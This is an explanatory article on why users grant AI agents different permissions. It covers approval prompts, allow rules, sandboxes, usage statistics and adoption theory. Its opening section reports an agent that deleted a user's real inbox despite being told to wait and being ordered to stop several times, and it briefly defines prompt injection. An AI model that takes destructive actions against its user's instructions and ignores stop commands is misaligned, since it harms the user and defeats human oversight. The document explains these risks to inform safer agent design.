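# Why security-minded users and early adopters grant AI agents different permissions

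## What is an agent permission, and who counts as security-minded or an early adopter?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as running commands or sending mail, to reach a goal its user sets. A permission determines what the agent may read, change, send, spend or run. Users make most of these decisions themselves. Some connect an agent to every account they own, while others keep it in an empty folder or don't use one at all. People often explain the difference by whether a user is an early adopter or security-minded. Early adopters take up a technology well before most of its eventual users. Security-minded users habitually look for ways a system could fail or be misused, whether or not they have technical training. Someone can be both, as was the person who had a widely discussed accident in February 2026.

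### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, working to get AI systems to do what people intend. In early 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and steer through messaging apps. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes it as a Silicon Valley darling whose website opens with an offer to clear the user's inbox. Yue ran it on a Mac mini, and for weeks it worked well on a small "toy" inbox. Tom's Hardware reported that she then pointed it at her real inbox while it was archiving old mail from other accounts. In her account on X, reproduced by the developer Simon Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

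The agent began deleting. Her screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

Yue's explanation is compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version. She says her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, but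 thought she might have missed something. It also reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. At Mobile World Congress the following week, Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, argued that if someone in Yue's job has this trouble, everybody should be asking how to delegate to agents safely. That seems right, though Yue was less careless than she first appears. She had run a trial on a low-stakes inbox, purged the instruction files and ordered the agent to wait, but none of these precautions changed what the software would carry out.

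### How an agent gets access

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with defined inputs, such as one that searches mail, writes a file or executes a command. The runtime, ordinary software around the model, combines the user's request, the session history and descriptions of the available tools into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the runtime makes the call, appends the result to the text and passes everything to the model again, until the task ends or the loop reaches its limit.

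The model only outputs text requesting a deletion, and the runtime carries it out. A reliable safeguard against deletion therefore has to be in the runtime or somewhere beyond it.

What the runtime can do depends in turn on what the user has given it. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw-style agents need keys for the language model, credentials for the user's accounts, local files and third-party plug-ins. A credential is a password, token or logged-in session that lets the agent act as its user. An agent that can run commands tends to get much of the rest too, because a command can read files and use sessions already open on the computer.

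A credential can also grant less access than its owner has. Many mail services will issue a read-only credential. Yue wanted suggestions, which the agent could have produced with read-only access. That access would also have made the deletion impossible, regardless of what the compaction dropped.

### Five ways to govern it

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has all the main permission mechanisms and unusually detailed documentation. Suppose a user connects it to a live mailbox through a command-line mail program and asks it to clear out 2,000 old messages.

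With approval prompts, the runtime stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and waits for the user to allow or refuse them. The agent can search the mailbox and draft a list, but it needs approval before it runs the first deletion command. If each command handles twenty messages, the limit in one search in Yue's screenshots, the whole job takes a hundred approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the likely result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

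Many prompts include an option to stop asking about that kind of action. Choosing it saves an allow rule, a standing instruction that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Anthropic's documentation also describes ask rules and deny rules. Our mailbox owner might allow archiving, keep a prompt for moving mail to the trash, and forbid permanent deletion. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

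How much a permission covers depends on how broadly the user writes the rule. Rules for commands match text, and an asterisk stands for any text. A rule that allows everything beginning with the mail program's name therefore covers deletion as well as search, and the real inbox as well as the toy one. Deny rules can miss a program when the agent invokes it in a different form, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a security boundary. Ask rules leave the decision to the user each time the agent tries to act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people each set four rules, one each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

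In automated review, a second model decides whether an action can go ahead. Claude Code does this in auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent releases. Its reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar systems or appear to stem from hostile content. Anthropic says auto mode does not guarantee safety. In the mailbox example, routine archiving would go through without a prompt. If the user had asked only for suggestions, the reviewer should block a mass deletion, provided it still receives the original request. A reviewer that saw only a compacted conversation could have the same gap as Yue's agent. Other designs use the reviewer as a filter. In Yan's experiment, the model passed doubtful actions to the user and never blocked anything itself.

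Bypass mode removes the checks, though Claude Code keeps a few, including deny rules. The agent deletes the 2,000 messages as fast as the commands can run, and if it has taken "old" to mean last month, the user finds out afterwards. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage.

Such an environment is a sandbox, which limits what an agent's actions can touch rather than judging each action. If the sandbox contains only an exported copy of a mailbox, the agent can delete every message without affecting the original. If it contains the live mail credential and a connection to the mail service, the sandbox still protects the computer but not the mail, because the deletion happens on the provider's server. A mail agent without access to live mail is of limited use, but every connection that makes it more useful also weakens the isolation.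 Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

"Confirm before acting" is not one of these five. Claude Code's runtime enforces its permission rules, whereas words in a prompt only influence what the model tries to do. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about the instruction files of OpenClaw-style agents, where later text can override the security guidance. Windows Central reports that after the accident, Yue's agent told her it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory. That rule, which is also just text for the model to read, was to show the plan, get approval, and then execute.

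### Permission, oversight and reach

It helps to separate three things that people talk about as a single amount of access: how much an agent may do, how closely anyone watches it, and how much damage its actions could cause.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes agency from autonomy. In the essay, agency is the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools, and autonomy is the extent to which the agent is designed to operate without the user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

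A permission's reach depends on what the agent's tools can access. Permission to delete files matters much more when the files are the only archive of a firm's accounts than when they are scratch copies. Whether the user can undo the action also matters. For example, users can usually recover deleted email from the trash for a while.

| Set-up | What the agent may do | Who checks each action | What it could damage |
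|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode in an empty sandbox | Run almost any command | Nobody | The sandbox |
| Approval prompts on a live mailbox | Whatever the user approves | The user | All mail in the account |
| Yue's agent on her real inbox | Run mail commands, deletion included | Nobody, despite the instruction to wait | All mail in the account |

Bypass mode in an empty sandbox may well be the safest of these, though it looks the most reckless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every wrong deletion in the sandbox goes through and takes the user five minutes to repair. On the live mailbox, approval prompts let the user catch nine wrong deletions in ten, but reconstructing the correspondence lost in the tenth takes two working days, or 960 minutes. The average wrong deletion then takes 5 minutes to repair under bypass mode and 96 under approval prompts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*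 similarly suggests that its most autonomous class of agent, which it regards as too risky for most purposes, may be justifiable in a closed environment. The comparison depends on the sandbox being empty, because a stored password or an open network connection lets the agent reach further than its user may realise.

An agent can cause harm through its own mistakes or because someone attacks it. Its mistakes include overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for. Yue's agent overreached without any attack. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, message or file, and the model follows them as though they came from the user.

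### Four kinds of user

Early adopters start using a technology before most people do. The sociologist Everett Rogers used the term more narrowly than it is used in everyday speech, to name one segment of a population. Security-mindedness is a habit of thought, such as a bookkeeper wondering who else can open the payroll file, and many programmers lack it. Because someone can have either trait without the other, there are four combinations.

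Yue and Willison are both security-minded early adopters. Willison was running OpenClaw by 1 February 2026, about ten weeks after the project's first commit, and he ran it in Docker, which keeps programs in isolated containers. Later that month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a Mac mini to experiment with agents of this type. He said he was "a bit sus'd" about running OpenClaw in particular, and was drawn to a rival that uses containers by default and has about 4,000 lines of code, few enough to audit.

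Some testimonials on OpenClaw's website come from early adopters who mention no security habits. One enthusiast describes agents running around the clock with access to "your files, Gmail, calendar, everything about you". Another writes, "It's running my company." These are probable examples, at best, of early adopters who aren't security-minded, since people seldom list their precautions in a line of praise.

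IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a reader's reaction to Yue's accident: "I'll stick to my supervised use of AI for now". The comment suggests a security-minded user who already uses AI but is holding off on letting it act alone.

The remaining people are neither early adopters nor in the habit of asking how things go wrong. They might typically first encounter an agent when it appears in a phone or mail app. The 113 people in Yan's experiment, US residents who work outside the software industry, may be a fair stand-in for this group, although Yan did not select them by how early they adopt technology or how they think about security.

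None of this determines what access a person will grant. Adopting an agent is a separate decision from giving it broad access. Willison and Yue fall into the same group, yet he ran OpenClaw in a container, while she gave it access to her live mail and relied on an instruction to control it. The same person can also decide differently from one task to the next. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions running at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's work for him, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review himself.

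## How much access do users grant in practice?

Kai is one engineer whose habits Anthropic chose to publish. For most other people, the best evidence is the usage data Anthropic collects from Claude Code. Anthropic released the fullest set of figures in August 2026, in the post announcing that automated review would become the default. The company used them to argue that manual approval works badly, so it matters what each figure measures.

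| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as move a file or start a program.

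Although all these people had adopted an agent, about 38% had never used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The other 62% are counted together, whether they once told Claude Code to stop asking about the command that runs their tests or have worked without permission checks for months.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten always starts in bypass mode and runs three times as many sessions as each of the others. They would produce a quarter of all sessions. Anthropic doesn't report what share of users start in bypass mode or where the sessions ran, so a security-minded user who bypasses checks inside an empty container counts the same as a careless one who does it on a laptop full of client files.

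Users approved 93% of prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode. If both posts count prompts the same way, the share that users refuse has since fallen from 7% to 3%. The drop is a little surprising. Allow rules remove routine prompts, so those that remain should be more doubtful, and people who are tired of prompts can switch to bypass mode, which should leave more patient users answering them. Perhaps the agent got better at proposing acceptable actions, or perhaps the remaining users got quicker to approve.

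Users approve much less readily when Claude Code presents a plan, a written outline of the work ahead. Independent logs show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted in to publishing them, and divided each session into turns, each made up of one request and the work that followed. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last step was to submit a finished plan, although such steps made up only 0.1% of everything the agents did. A user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, so plan rejections don't measure caution about access. They do suggest that people who click through prompts still stop and read when deciding what the agent should work on.

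### Why a rule for Python allows everything

According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), such as Python or Node. If both percentages are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, only about 1.5% of users have shell rules and keep all of them narrow.

Allow rules match text, so a rule for Python covers any command that begins with "python". The rest of the command can name a script of any length or contain the code itself, and Python's standard functions can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. An agent that can run any Python command can therefore do nearly anything the user's account can do.

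Suppose a user allows Python so that the agent can run a test script, and forbids the usual command for deleting files. The agent can still pass Python one line of code that deletes a folder. Because this command matches only the allow rule, it runs without a prompt.

Anthropic puts the run commands of package managers in the same category. These commands run scripts specified in a project's own files, which an agent working on the project can usually edit. Auto mode suspends all such rules until the user leaves it, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would bypass the reviewer.

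Anthropic says many users set up these rules for convenience. This is plausible, because a programmer may run Python thirty times an hour with a slightly different command each time, and a rule for one exact command would hardly reduce the interruptions. But this explanation doesn't show whether these users knew how much they were allowing. Someone who allows every shell command presumably understands how broad that is, while someone who allows every Python command may think they have allowed only one tool.

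A broad rule can also be part of a careful set-up. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of coding agents doing social science, includes its Claude Code settings in an appendix. The settings allow every shell command, but also turn on the sandbox and block web searches, the usual download commands, and access to folders of login keys. Blocking the download commands would achieve little alone, because a Python script can fetch a web page without them, so the protection depends heavily on the sandbox. A user with the same settings would be among the 5% in Anthropic's count.

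### Other records of permissions

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's data, but many programmers store their agent's configuration files with their code, much of which is public. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) proposes using these files to compare projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise them closely.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 10,008 public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 6,145 agent configuration files. Only 31 of those files (0.5%) explicitly declared what the agent may do. By comparison, a third of the 24,436 files that configure GitHub's own automation declared permissions.

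The 0.5% figure is a poor guide to how many people set permissions. The search included instruction files, which describe a project to the model in prose and wouldn't normally contain permission settings. The program that looked for the settings was also unreliable, since six of its 37 hits were false. The study calls the result indicative.

A bigger problem is that the most important settings don't take effect from a repository. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's files cannot put a user into bypass mode or auto mode. If they specify bypass mode, the session starts with manual approval instead. This protects people who download a stranger's project from having their permission checks switched off. It also means that anyone counting project files will miss the choices people make in their personal settings or when they start the program. Some developers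 publish their personal settings too, but they are not a random sample.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence about agents other than Claude Code. The study sampled 998,481 actions taken through the interface on which other developers build agents with Anthropic's models, and used a model to classify each one. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%). The figures for human involvement are upper estimates because the model sometimes detected a person where there was none.

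Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. If Claude Code's users see similar requests, approving most of them is reasonable, and the harm depends on what happens with the few irreversible ones.

### Do people grant more as they gain experience?

The same study, which Anthropic published in February 2026, compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, in which the agent works without any manual approval. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

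Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approval reflects steadily growing trust, though it also mentions the default settings as a possible cause.

The chart covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out 152 days after that date. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five or more a day. The right-hand end of the curve therefore contains only very heavy users, while the left-hand end contains everyone's first sessions, so the curve doesn't follow a fixed group of people from their first session to their 750th. The heavy users aren't necessarily early adopters, because the chart leaves out everyone who signed up before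 that date.

People may well learn to trust the agent. After fifty sessions without an accident, someone might decide the prompts are a waste of time and turn them off. But three other processes would produce the same curve.

Cautious people might drop out or use the agent less. Suppose 100 people start, and 20 of them auto-approve everything from the first day while the rest never do. If 16 of the 20 reach 750 sessions, but only 24 of the other 80 do, then 16 of the 40 people left are auto-approving. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Cautious users could fall behind simply because answering prompts takes time. Sign-up dates could have a similar effect. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people who had just joined could appear only at the left of the chart. If they were more cautious than the people who joined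 in autumn, they would have lowered the auto-approval rate there.

The kind of work people give agents might change, and someone who watches every step of a delicate repair might let the agent draft a report unattended. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. However, the sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so the study can't show whether individuals moved from one kind of work to another as they gained experience.

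Finally, people might be slow to discover the settings. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to find out that they could turn this off. Someone who would have chosen auto-approve on the first day might not have heard of it until the hundredth session.

Data that followed the same users over time could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | One person's auto-approve rate | Further evidence to look for |
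|---|---|---|
| Learning to trust | Climbs with successful sessions, even on the same kind of task | It falls after an accident |
| Cautious users dropping out | Stays flat | People who quit or slow down had lower rates from the start |
| Change of tasks | Follows the kind of work, and stays flat within each kind | It falls when the person returns to the old work |
| Slow discovery of settings | Jumps once and stays high | A message explaining the setting brings the jump forward |

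The curve's gradual rise doesn't show whether trust or discovery of the setting caused it. Even if each person changed the setting abruptly, the average would rise smoothly because people would do so after different numbers of sessions. Anthropic also smoothed the line before publishing it. A simple first check would be to redraw the chart using only people who eventually reached 750 sessions. If their line starts near 40%, dropout and differences in use explain most of the rise. Data from before August 2026 would suit this best, because the default changed that month and new users no longer have to find the setting.

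Some evidence suggests that individuals do change, although it comes from code review rather than permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% less so. The rise followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. Dropout can't explain it, because the comparison is within the same people. Easier work seems unlikely because the typical submission didn't get smaller, and a general softening of standards seems unlikely because approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months.

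It is harder to say whether these reviewers had learned something or had stopped paying attention. Comments per review fell by 22%, and reviewers who became more approving tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues think habituation, a fading response to something that keeps recurring, fits this better than well-founded trust. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, and reviewers would find less to comment on in better code. The study makes it more likely that some people also come to approve permission prompts more readily, but it doesn't show how much of the rise from 20% to 40% they account for.

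The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching more closely. A user who answers permission prompts can stop an unwanted action by refusing it, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt. Moving to auto-approve could raise the interruption rate even if the user paid no more attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%).

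Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns, with little change between January and September 2026. They describe their users as early adopters, yet this rate is close to the one Anthropic reports for beginners. The two studies may count interruptions differently. Early adopters also may not have run hundreds of sessions with any one tool.

### What people say they would allow

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who work in software how they decide what to permit. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Their answers sound much stricter than the behavior recorded in the telemetry. Most respondents said they would never let an agent have sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or root access (full administrative control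 of a computer, 56.1%). Most would therefore have ruled out Yue's set-up, which gave an agent access to email.

Almost all of these respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, 82.2% to grant access in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% to grant access with clear bounds. They seem to care about what an agent can reach as well as what kind of action it takes.

Although 47.7% of them said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% admitted skimming them and 20.6% admitted approving them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

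Differences between the samples explain some of the gap. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The survey also skipped the permission questions for anyone who hadn't noticed agents asking for permission. This could have excluded people who had switched the prompts off from the start, although it removed only eight respondents. The survey counts each respondent once, while heavy users of Claude Code contribute far more prompts and sessions to Anthropic's figures than occasional users do.

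Self-reporting probably also explains some of the difference. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agent was doing, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it to a researcher, described partial understanding or none. People may similarly overestimate how carefully they read prompts.

But even people who know themselves perfectly could produce both sets of figures. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and ten of them involve sensitive data or root access. A user who refuses those ten and twenty others has still approved 97%. An approval rate means little without knowing how many requests should have been refused. For that reason, Anthropic also ran an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command.

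Refusing in principle is also easier than refusing in the middle of a task. A survey question names the sensitive data, but a prompt may show only a command, and the user has to work out that the script reads a folder containing client records. Each prompt holds up the task too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they set rules in advance, but when the requests arrived, people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

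A standing rule removes even that opportunity to refuse. A programmer who would never give an agent sensitive data may have set a rule months ago that lets it run Python without asking. Without a sandbox, any script the agent runs can read every file that the programmer's account can open. The programmer never approved access to sensitive data as such, so they could honestly tell the survey that they would refuse it when the agent may already have it.

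The options a prompt offers probably also affect how much access users grant. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a prototype that lets users approve a bounded class of actions, so later requests within that boundary need no prompt. Participants granted scoped permissions 46.3% of the time with the prototype, against 13.3% in the comparison condition, and 41.9% of the agent's actions then needed no new prompt. The study had only 16 participants, but 56.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Some people who now allow every Python command might have accepted a narrower permission if the prompt had offered one.

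## Who takes up agents first, and what makes them willing to grant more?

Anthropic's usage data show what Claude Code's users allow, but little about who those users are or why they started when they did. Long before AI agents existed, sociologists studied who takes up new technologies and why, often among farmers and households. Everett Rogers gave this research its standard form in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962 and in its fifth edition by 2003. In the third edition, the chapter *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption* covers what makes an innovation spread, and the next chapter covers who adopts it early.

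### Rogers's five categories

Rogers sorts people by innovativeness, meaning how early they adopt new ideas compared with others in the same social system. The number of people adopting each year usually roughly follows a bell curve. Adoption starts slowly because few people know a user at first. It speeds up as users tell their peers, then slows again as they run out of people to tell.

He then divides the curve at the average adoption date and at whole standard deviations from it. The standard deviation measures how widely adoption dates spread around the average.

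| Category | When they adopt | Share of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the mean | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | Between two and one before the mean | 13.5% |
| Early majority | Within one before the mean | 34% |
| Late majority | Within one after the mean | 34% |
| Laggards | More than one after the mean | 16% |

If people took up mail agents five years after launch on average, with a standard deviation of two years, Rogers would class those who started in the first year as innovators and those who started in the second or third as early adopters. In everyday speech, people call both groups early adopters.

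The cut-off dates depend on the whole adoption curve, so nobody can yet sort today's agent users into Rogers's categories. A person who installed OpenClaw in February 2026 might turn out to be an innovator, or might fall near the middle of the curve if agents never spread much further. Rogers also says the categories have no natural breaks between them.

Rogers describes innovators as venturesome almost to the point of obsession. They have enough money to absorb a loss when an innovation fails, and they can understand complex technology and cope with uncertainty. Their neighbours don't necessarily respect them. Early adopters, in his narrower sense, are more respected locally. Others ask them for advice, and they keep that respect by choosing innovations well.

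This suggests that innovators would grant agents broad access soon after they start, while Rogers's early adopters would test an agent more carefully because their reputation depends on it. But being able to absorb losses helps more with some permissions than others. A wealthy user can replace a computer that an agent has wrecked, or buy the agent a spare one in advance, as Karpathy did, but can't buy back the confidentiality of a letter that the agent has sent to the wrong person. Much of that loss also falls on whoever the letter was about, whereas a farmer who tries a new seed mostly risks his own crop.

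Rogers found that earlier adopters tend to be richer and better educated, but the anthropologist Frank Cancian argued that early adoption doesn't rise steadily with status. He expected people of lower-middle status to adopt an innovation before those of upper-middle status while it is still uncertain, until about a quarter of people have adopted it, because they have less to lose. With agents, much of what people can lose is in their accounts. A student with a nearly empty mailbox might connect an agent to it on the first evening, while a much richer solicitor with ten years of client correspondence might hold off.

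Late adopters could end up granting broad access faster than anyone else. Rogers reports that laggards move from a first trial to full-scale use more quickly than innovators and early adopters do, because their peers' experience partly replaces a trial of their own. Someone whose colleagues have all run agents for two years may see no point in starting with a test inbox. That is reasonable only if the colleagues' set-ups were similar, since two years without incident in a container are little evidence of how an agent will behave on a live mailbox.

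### Why some permissions spread faster than others

Rogers also identifies five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. In the studies he collected, they explained 49% to 87% of the variation in the rate of adoption. He was writing about whole innovations, but granting a permission is also a decision to adopt something, so the attributes may help predict which permissions people will grant.

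| Attribute | What Rogers means by it | What it suggests about permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | It seems better than what it replaces | People grant more where approving each step costs them the most time |
| Compatibility | It fits their values, experience and needs | An executive whose assistant already reads their mail may let an agent read it |
| Complexity | It seems hard to understand or use | People choose one broad permission over several narrow ones |
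| Trialability | They can try it on a small scale | People grant more if they can begin with read-only access or a sandbox |
| Observability | Others can see the results | People copy colleagues whose agents visibly save time |

Complexity normally slows adoption, but it could lead users to grant agents more access, because broad permissions are often simpler to set. One rule that lets an agent run Python takes less thought than twenty rules for particular scripts. Observability may also increase access, because a whole team can see that a colleague finished early, but a password that an agent has copied into a log file may go unnoticed for months.

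The argument from complexity has better support. Rogers cites a review of 75 studies that found stronger evidence linking adoption to relative advantage, compatibility and complexity than to trialability and observability.

Rogers also describes overadoption, in which people take up something that experts think they should reject. They may know too little about it, misjudge its consequences or want the status it brings. One of his examples is the CAT scanner, an expensive medical imaging machine. American hospitals and clinics had six scanners in 1973 and 1,471 in 1980, and some may have bought theirs partly for prestige. A programmer who enjoys being known for running five unattended agents has a similar reason to keep permissions broad, whether or not the work needs them.

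### Adopting because the need is greatest

Some people start early because they have an urgent problem to solve. Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, calls them lead users. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988), he defines them as people who have needs months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a great deal from a solution.

He and his colleague Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. They surveyed 136 users and used a statistical procedure to sort them into 38 lead users and 98 others. The lead users had first used computer-aided design in 1973 on average, and the others in 1980. Among the lead users, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the rest. The sorting accounts for some of that gap, because building a system was one of the measures used to identify lead users.

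Experts from five lead-user firms then specified a new system. Later, 71 users compared it with three alternatives, including their existing system, and 78.6% ranked the new system first. In this case, lead users and other users had similar preferences.

A lead user of agents might be a recruiter who answers 300 applicants a day. She would give an agent access to her mail because the job requires it, even if she dislikes taking risks. She might also build safeguards that nobody sells yet, such as a separate account that receives only applications. Schreier, Oberhauser and Prügl (2007), in *Lead users and the adoption and diffusion of new products*, found that lead users in two extreme-sports communities saw new technologies as less complex than other users did. If this is true of agents too, lead users would find narrow permissions easier to set up.

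Rogers and von Hippel emphasise different parts of the same calculation. A user who weighs up a permission should grant it if

*b* > *p* × *L*,

where *b* is the benefit, *p* is the chance of an accident and *L* is what the accident would cost. Imagine that giving an agent access to mail carries a 2% chance each year of an accident that takes 100 hours to repair. The expected cost is two hours a year. The recruiter, who saves 50 hours, should grant it, while someone who would save one hour should not. An innovator who keeps the agent on a spare account, where an accident would cost only ten hours, has an expected cost of twelve minutes and should grant it even to save one hour.

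So the recruiter grants access because *b* is large, and the innovator because *L* is small. They would respond differently to a permission they have no immediate use for. The innovator might connect a bank account just to see what the agent does with it, but the recruiter would have no reason to.

### Comet's first users

The largest study of who adopts a general-purpose agent covers Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), whose authors mostly work at Perplexity, analysed data from millions of people between July and October 2025. It counted someone as an adopter after one request that led the agent to control the browser or act in another application, such as email.

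| When the cohort got access | Share of Comet users | Share of agent adopters | Share of agent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| 13 August | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| 2 October (general release) | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

The average user in the July cohort was twice as likely to adopt the agent as the average user in the October cohort, and made nine times as many agent requests.

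Much of the ninefold difference arises because the July cohort had more time to make requests. The data end on 22 October, which gave the July cohort 105 days and the October cohort 20. Dividing by the days available reduces the ratio from nine to about 1.7.

About half of all agent requests in the study came in the 20 days after general release. If the October cohort had no access before then, its 32.7% of requests all belong to that half, which leaves about 17% for the two earlier cohorts. Those cohorts made up 32.6% of users, so over the same 20 days they made only about 1.1 times as many requests per person as the October cohort. This ratio is approximate because "half" is rounded, and the newcomers may have been experimenting more than they would later. But it suggests that people who got access early weren't dramatically heavier users once everyone could use the agent. Earlier access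 also gave them more time to make the single request that counts as adoption.

Perplexity's release plan also influenced who the early users were. Subscribers paying $200 a month and some people from a waiting list got access in July, and subscribers paying $20 a month got it in August. These early users fit Rogers's description of innovators as people with money to spare, but Perplexity had selected them partly by what they paid.

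The study left out anyone who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training, and all requests made in the browser's incognito mode. Security-minded people probably opt out and use incognito mode more often than others, so many of them may be missing from the data.

Yang and colleagues also used a model to infer the occupations of 100,000 Comet users from their queries. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means an occupation's share of agent adopters or requests was larger than its share of Comet users.

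| Occupation | Share of Comet users | Adopter ratio | Request ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, events and tourism | 2.5% | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| Marketing and sales | 7.2% | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| Management and entrepreneurship | 6.5% | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Digital technology | 26.4% | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Financial services | 10.0% | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Students | 12.4% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Education | 7.7% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
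| Healthcare and human services | 4.9% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Public service and safety | 3.4% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

People in digital technology were the largest group, accounting for 28% of adopters and 30% of requests. But they also made up over a quarter of Comet's users, so they were only slightly more likely than the average user to try the agent. Technical interest may have drawn them to the browser more than to the agent. Salespeople and managers were keener on the agent. The high figure for hospitality might be partly an error, because the model could misclassify people who plan a lot of trips as tourism workers.

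### Trying an agent and keeping it

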